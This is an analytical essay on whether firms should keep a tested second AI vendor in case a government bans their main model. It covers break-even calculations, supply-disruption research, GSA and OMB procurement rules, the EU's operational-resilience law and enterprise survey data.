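Tern's customer also has a reason to help. If a stopped scheduler cost the aerospace firm $10,000 a day too, a second vendor would save the two firms $850,000 together, and their joint break-even chance would be about 7%. The aerospace firm could pay half of Tern's readiness costs and still come out ahead at any chance above 7.5%. Sharing those costs would probably do more for the Navy's aircraft than another questionnaire.

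A firm should run the calculation separately for each use of AI. For Tern's coding assistants, T1 is close to zero, so a second vendor would save almost nothing.

### When the second vendor goes too

A second vendor is no use if the government bars it along with the main one. Let q be the chance that this happens, given that the main vendor has gone. The saving then arrives only 1 − q of the time, and readiness pays when

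p > c / ((1 − q)((T1 − T2)L + M − m)).

At q = 30%, Tern's expected saving falls from $450,000 to $315,000 and its break-even rises to 19%. The large firm's break-even rises only from 3.4% to 4.8%. This slightly understates Tern's saving, because its evaluation set would still speed up the move to a third vendor. Even so, firms that choose a backup for price or quality may overlook what matters most, which is that it should not fail for the same reasons as the original.

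Vendors can fail together if a customer demands the same contract term from all of them. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026 covered every Defense Department AI contract, so any supplier with usage limits like Anthropic's would have faced the same demand. In March the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar term for civilian purchasing. Its standard AI clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the vendors' own safety policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes in each contract, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

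The danger remains because the D.C. Circuit's September ruling let the Pentagon treat a vendor's openly stated limits as a supply chain risk. A defence contractor choosing a backup should read each candidate's usage policy and check whether the vendor has signed the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI, Google and xAI have replaced Claude on classified work, so they are safer choices in this respect than a vendor that has never negotiated with the Pentagon.

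Two models may also depend on the same supplier. If Tern reached both through a single Amazon account, it would lose both if that account were closed. The Pentagon now uses several models, but in the Maven targeting system they all run inside Palantir's software. The department is also relying more on Palantir. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported on a memo ordering agencies to find uses for the company's products. Having one integrator made it easier to replace models, but replacing Palantir itself would be much harder.

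The shared risk that is hardest to avoid is having both vendors under the same government. Washington could restrict any American developer's models as it did Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a European bank with two American vendors is less diversified than it looks. An American contractor could in principle keep a foreign backup, but US rules discourage it. Section 1532 keeps Chinese models out of defence work, and under the June draft of GSA's clause, contractors were to "maximize" their use of models from US companies. Buying American may well be right for security, but it exposes contractors to one government's decisions.

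An open-weight model avoids most of these problems, because a vendor can't withdraw a file that is already on Tern's server. Using the invented figures, it is worth its cost above 19%, the same as the second vendor's break-even once there is a 30% chance of losing both. It is less secure legally, however, since the Homeland Security order on DeepSeek covered downloaded weights. GSA's final clause also treats models that publish only their weights less favourably than fully open ones, whose makers also publish their code and data. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), prime contractors don't have to pass foreign-control requirements down for fully open models. Tern's safest reserve would be an American model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which the Pentagon uses.

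### What research on supply disruption adds

Manufacturers have faced the question of whether a second supplier is worth its cost for decades, with parts and raw materials. Brian Tomlin, an operations researcher, modelled it in *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies* (2006). In his model, a firm can buy one product from an unreliable supplier or from a reliable one that charges more. It can hold stock, buy from the reliable supplier all the time, switch to that supplier only during a disruption, or accept the losses.

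The best choice depends on how often disruptions happen and how long they last, as well as the total time lost. A supplier that is out of action 1% of the time could be unavailable for one day roughly every three months, or for 37 days once in ten years. A day's stock covers the short interruptions, but covering the long one would mean storing 37 days' worth for years. Tomlin found that, for the same share of time lost, buying from the reliable supplier becomes better than holding stock as disruptions grow rarer and longer.

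Vendor bans are rare and long, which favours a second source over holding stock. Buyers can hardly stockpile AI output anyway, because nobody can store answers to notes that mechanics have not written yet. The closest equivalent to stock is an open-weight model, whose capacity doesn't run down with use.

Tomlin also found that switching to the reliable supplier only in an emergency often cuts costs considerably if that supplier can raise output quickly. AI vendors may not be able to do this after a ban, so a backup contract should state how many requests the firm may send from the first day. Even when the supplier has that flexibility, measures taken in advance tend to do better than emergency switching if disruptions are rare.

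That last result only partly applies to AI. In the model, everyone knows which supplier is reliable, and always buying from it removes the risk. AI customers cannot tell in advance which vendor is safe from a ban. Before February 2026, Anthropic would have looked like the safe choice for classified work.

Protective measures also partly replace one another. Lücker and Seifert, in *Building up Resilience in a Pharmaceutical Supply Chain*, studied a drug maker that could hold reserve stock, use two sources and keep spare capacity, and found that it needed less reserve stock when it had a second source. A firm with a tested second vendor likewise gains less from keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and a firm of thirty people shouldn't pay for both.

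A buyer can also try to make its existing supplier more dependable. Tuck School of Business' *Strengthening the Weakest Link* describes work by Tomlin and colleagues comparing this approach with dual sourcing, and notes that research had largely overlooked this approach. Toyota can send engineers to a parts maker, but Tern can't do the same with Anthropic, and better engineering at Anthropic would not have prevented the ban. The Defense Department was better placed because it could have settled its terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons before it built Claude into its systems.

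### Contract terms and official rules

Contract terms can shorten an interruption, though some of them help much less in a ban than in a commercial dispute.

| Term | What the firm should ask for | Use in a government ban |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning before the vendor retires or changes a model | Little, because the government sets the date |
| Transition help | A period when the old and new services both run | Only if the order allows a phase-out |
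| Data return | Copies of prompts, records and training examples in a usable format | High, if the firm collects them before access ends |
| Termination | A right to cancel without paying for the rest of the term if the law forbids use | High |

GSA's final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, contains a version of most of these. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new ones side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to copy this, because a firm can't tell from notice alone whether the replacement works. This is good advice, although "reasonable efforts" is a weak obligation, and a thirty-person firm will rarely get better terms than the vendor's standard click-through agreement.

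The period also doesn't help a firm that has no test cases of its own. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one Claude model on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tools on the same day. A firm that had built its tests inside those tools would have had to rebuild them while changing models. Zava recommends checking the retirement dates of testing tools as well as models. Keeping the test cases in an ordinary file that works with any vendor is safer still.

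Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or software company, which cannot keep a model available after its developer retires it. When that happens, GSA requires only that the contractor pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. Baker Botts raised a similar problem with the March draft, citing a 200-person company that would have had to answer for an AI provider whose standard terms it could not negotiate. The final clause is easier on such firms because it requires "best efforts" to check subcontractors.

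Other parts of the final clause make it easier for the government to leave than for the vendor. The government may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, it can charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order that is at most $100,000, which a small firm might survive. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

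When a contract ends, the vendor must also delete government data and anything it custom-trained for the agency, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential data but could destroy what the agency needs for its next model, so the agency should collect its training examples before the deletion.

Before this clause, the White House budget office (OMB, 2024) had already told agencies to take steps to prevent vendor lock-in, or dependence on one supplier, when buying AI. The Trump administration replaced that memo with OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which kept the aim. Contracts must include protections, such as requiring the vendor to pass on its knowledge and let the agency move its data and models. Agencies must test systems on data the vendor cannot see, which in practice means keeping an evaluation set.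 Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work out with the vendor how to keep access to its data.

The agencies that cut off Claude within hours in February 2026 left themselves no time for that step. The memo also excludes national security systems, so it did not cover Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the government depended most on a single model. That exclusion is hard to justify on continuity grounds, because a commander needs a working replacement more than a human resources office does, though secrecy may call for different contract wording. The memo doesn't cover AI that contractors choose to use in their own work either, so it places no requirements on Tern.

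The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, goes further. For any technology service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to them. Contracts must provide for the return of data and for a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm switches.

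The law requires firms to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace and whether several of their contracts depend on the same company or closely connected ones, then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. It doesn't require a second vendor, which is sensible because requiring two vendors for everything would make small firms pay for protection that, by the break-even calculation, they don't need. The strict duties apply only to critical functions, which also fits with calculating the break-even separately for each use. But a transition period in a contract cannot override a government order, so a European bank would still need an alternative that works on the first day of a ban.

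### How many organisations have a spare

Surveys suggest that using several vendors is common. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 81% of large companies were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*. In *Change*, a survey by the software company Box, 44% of respondents called using several models the best way to expand AI, 23% standardised on one, and 32% thought it depended on the task.

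Okta, which provides log-in services, counted the applications that more than 20,000 organisations used instead of relying on executives' answers. In June 2026 most of its larger customers used more than one AI platform, and the share with only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points in a month. However, Okta counted Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so an organisation that uses Word and ChatGPT has two vendors by this measure. Including models that firms reach through cloud companies, which Okta left out, would raise the figure.

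None of these figures measures how many organisations could move a given job to another vendor. A company that writes code with Claude and drafts emails with ChatGPT has two vendors but may have no backup for either task. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey by the automation company Zapier that asked about preparation more directly. Zapier surveyed 542 US executives whose organisations pay for AI, and finished three weeks before President Trump's order against Anthropic.

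Of those executives, 44% used several vendors to spread risk, 42% had contingency plans and 35% used open-source alternatives. Nearly three-quarters expected that losing their main vendor overnight would stop at least one important function or most of their operations. Yet 89% thought they could switch within four weeks, and 13% within a day.

Two-thirds of respondents had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those, or about 38% of everyone surveyed, said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected. Since 89% believed they could switch within a month, at least a quarter of all respondents must have held that belief despite a failed or difficult migration. Some may have become faster with experience. Others were probably thinking of the time needed to sign a new contract, not to test the new model on their own work.

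Zapier sells software for switching between models, so it gains from worrying its readers, and executives may not know their systems in detail. But the gap between expectation and experience fits Verint's and the Pentagon's efforts to replace Claude, where connecting a new model was easier than the rest of the work. If the optimism is widespread, many firms are greatly underestimating T1 when they decide they don't need a backup.

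### The case against a second vendor

A backup goes out of date because vendors update and retire models so often that last year's test may have been run on a model that no longer exists. The $60,000 in Tern's calculation is therefore a permanent yearly cost. A firm that pays for the first year and then lets the tests lapse has only an exit plan again, and may not realise it until the day of the cut-off.

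Tern's twelve programmers would also learn each model's mistakes less well if they divided their work between two. This is a strong reason for a small firm not to use several vendors in daily work. It is a weaker objection to a backup that two people test four times a year, though the repair crews would still first encounter the backup's mistakes in an emergency.

A second vendor is another company that may hold the firm's data, and it adds another set of access keys that could be stolen. Tern can limit these risks by testing the backup with old notes stripped of customers' details and sending live notes only after a switch. A defence contractor may also need its customer's approval before sending any government data to the backup. It should get that approval in advance, because waiting for it during a ban could use up most of the days the second vendor was meant to save.

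Splitting purchases between vendors can weaken a firm's bargaining position because it may lose a volume discount. OMB's 2025 memo treats bulk pricing, minimum spending and exclusive discounts as practices that push customers towards a single vendor. For a large buyer, the lost discount belongs in c and could be its biggest part. A small firm that pays the published price has no discount to lose. A tested alternative can also strengthen a buyer's bargaining position, since a vendor has less room to raise prices for a customer who can leave quickly.

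Even with a perfect backup, contractors would have borne many of the costs that the Anthropic orders imposed. Tern would still have had to answer its customer's form and decide what to do about its old code and the airline version. A backup doesn't change these costs, so they cancel out of the break-even calculation.

Each extra vendor raises the chance that a firm will have to deal with a ban. If two vendors each have an independent 8% yearly chance of being banned, the chance of at least one ban is about 15%. A firm that uses both vendors live would have to search and change its product whichever one was banned. Tern could remove an idle backup by closing one account, as long as it had kept the backup's test answers out of the software it delivers.
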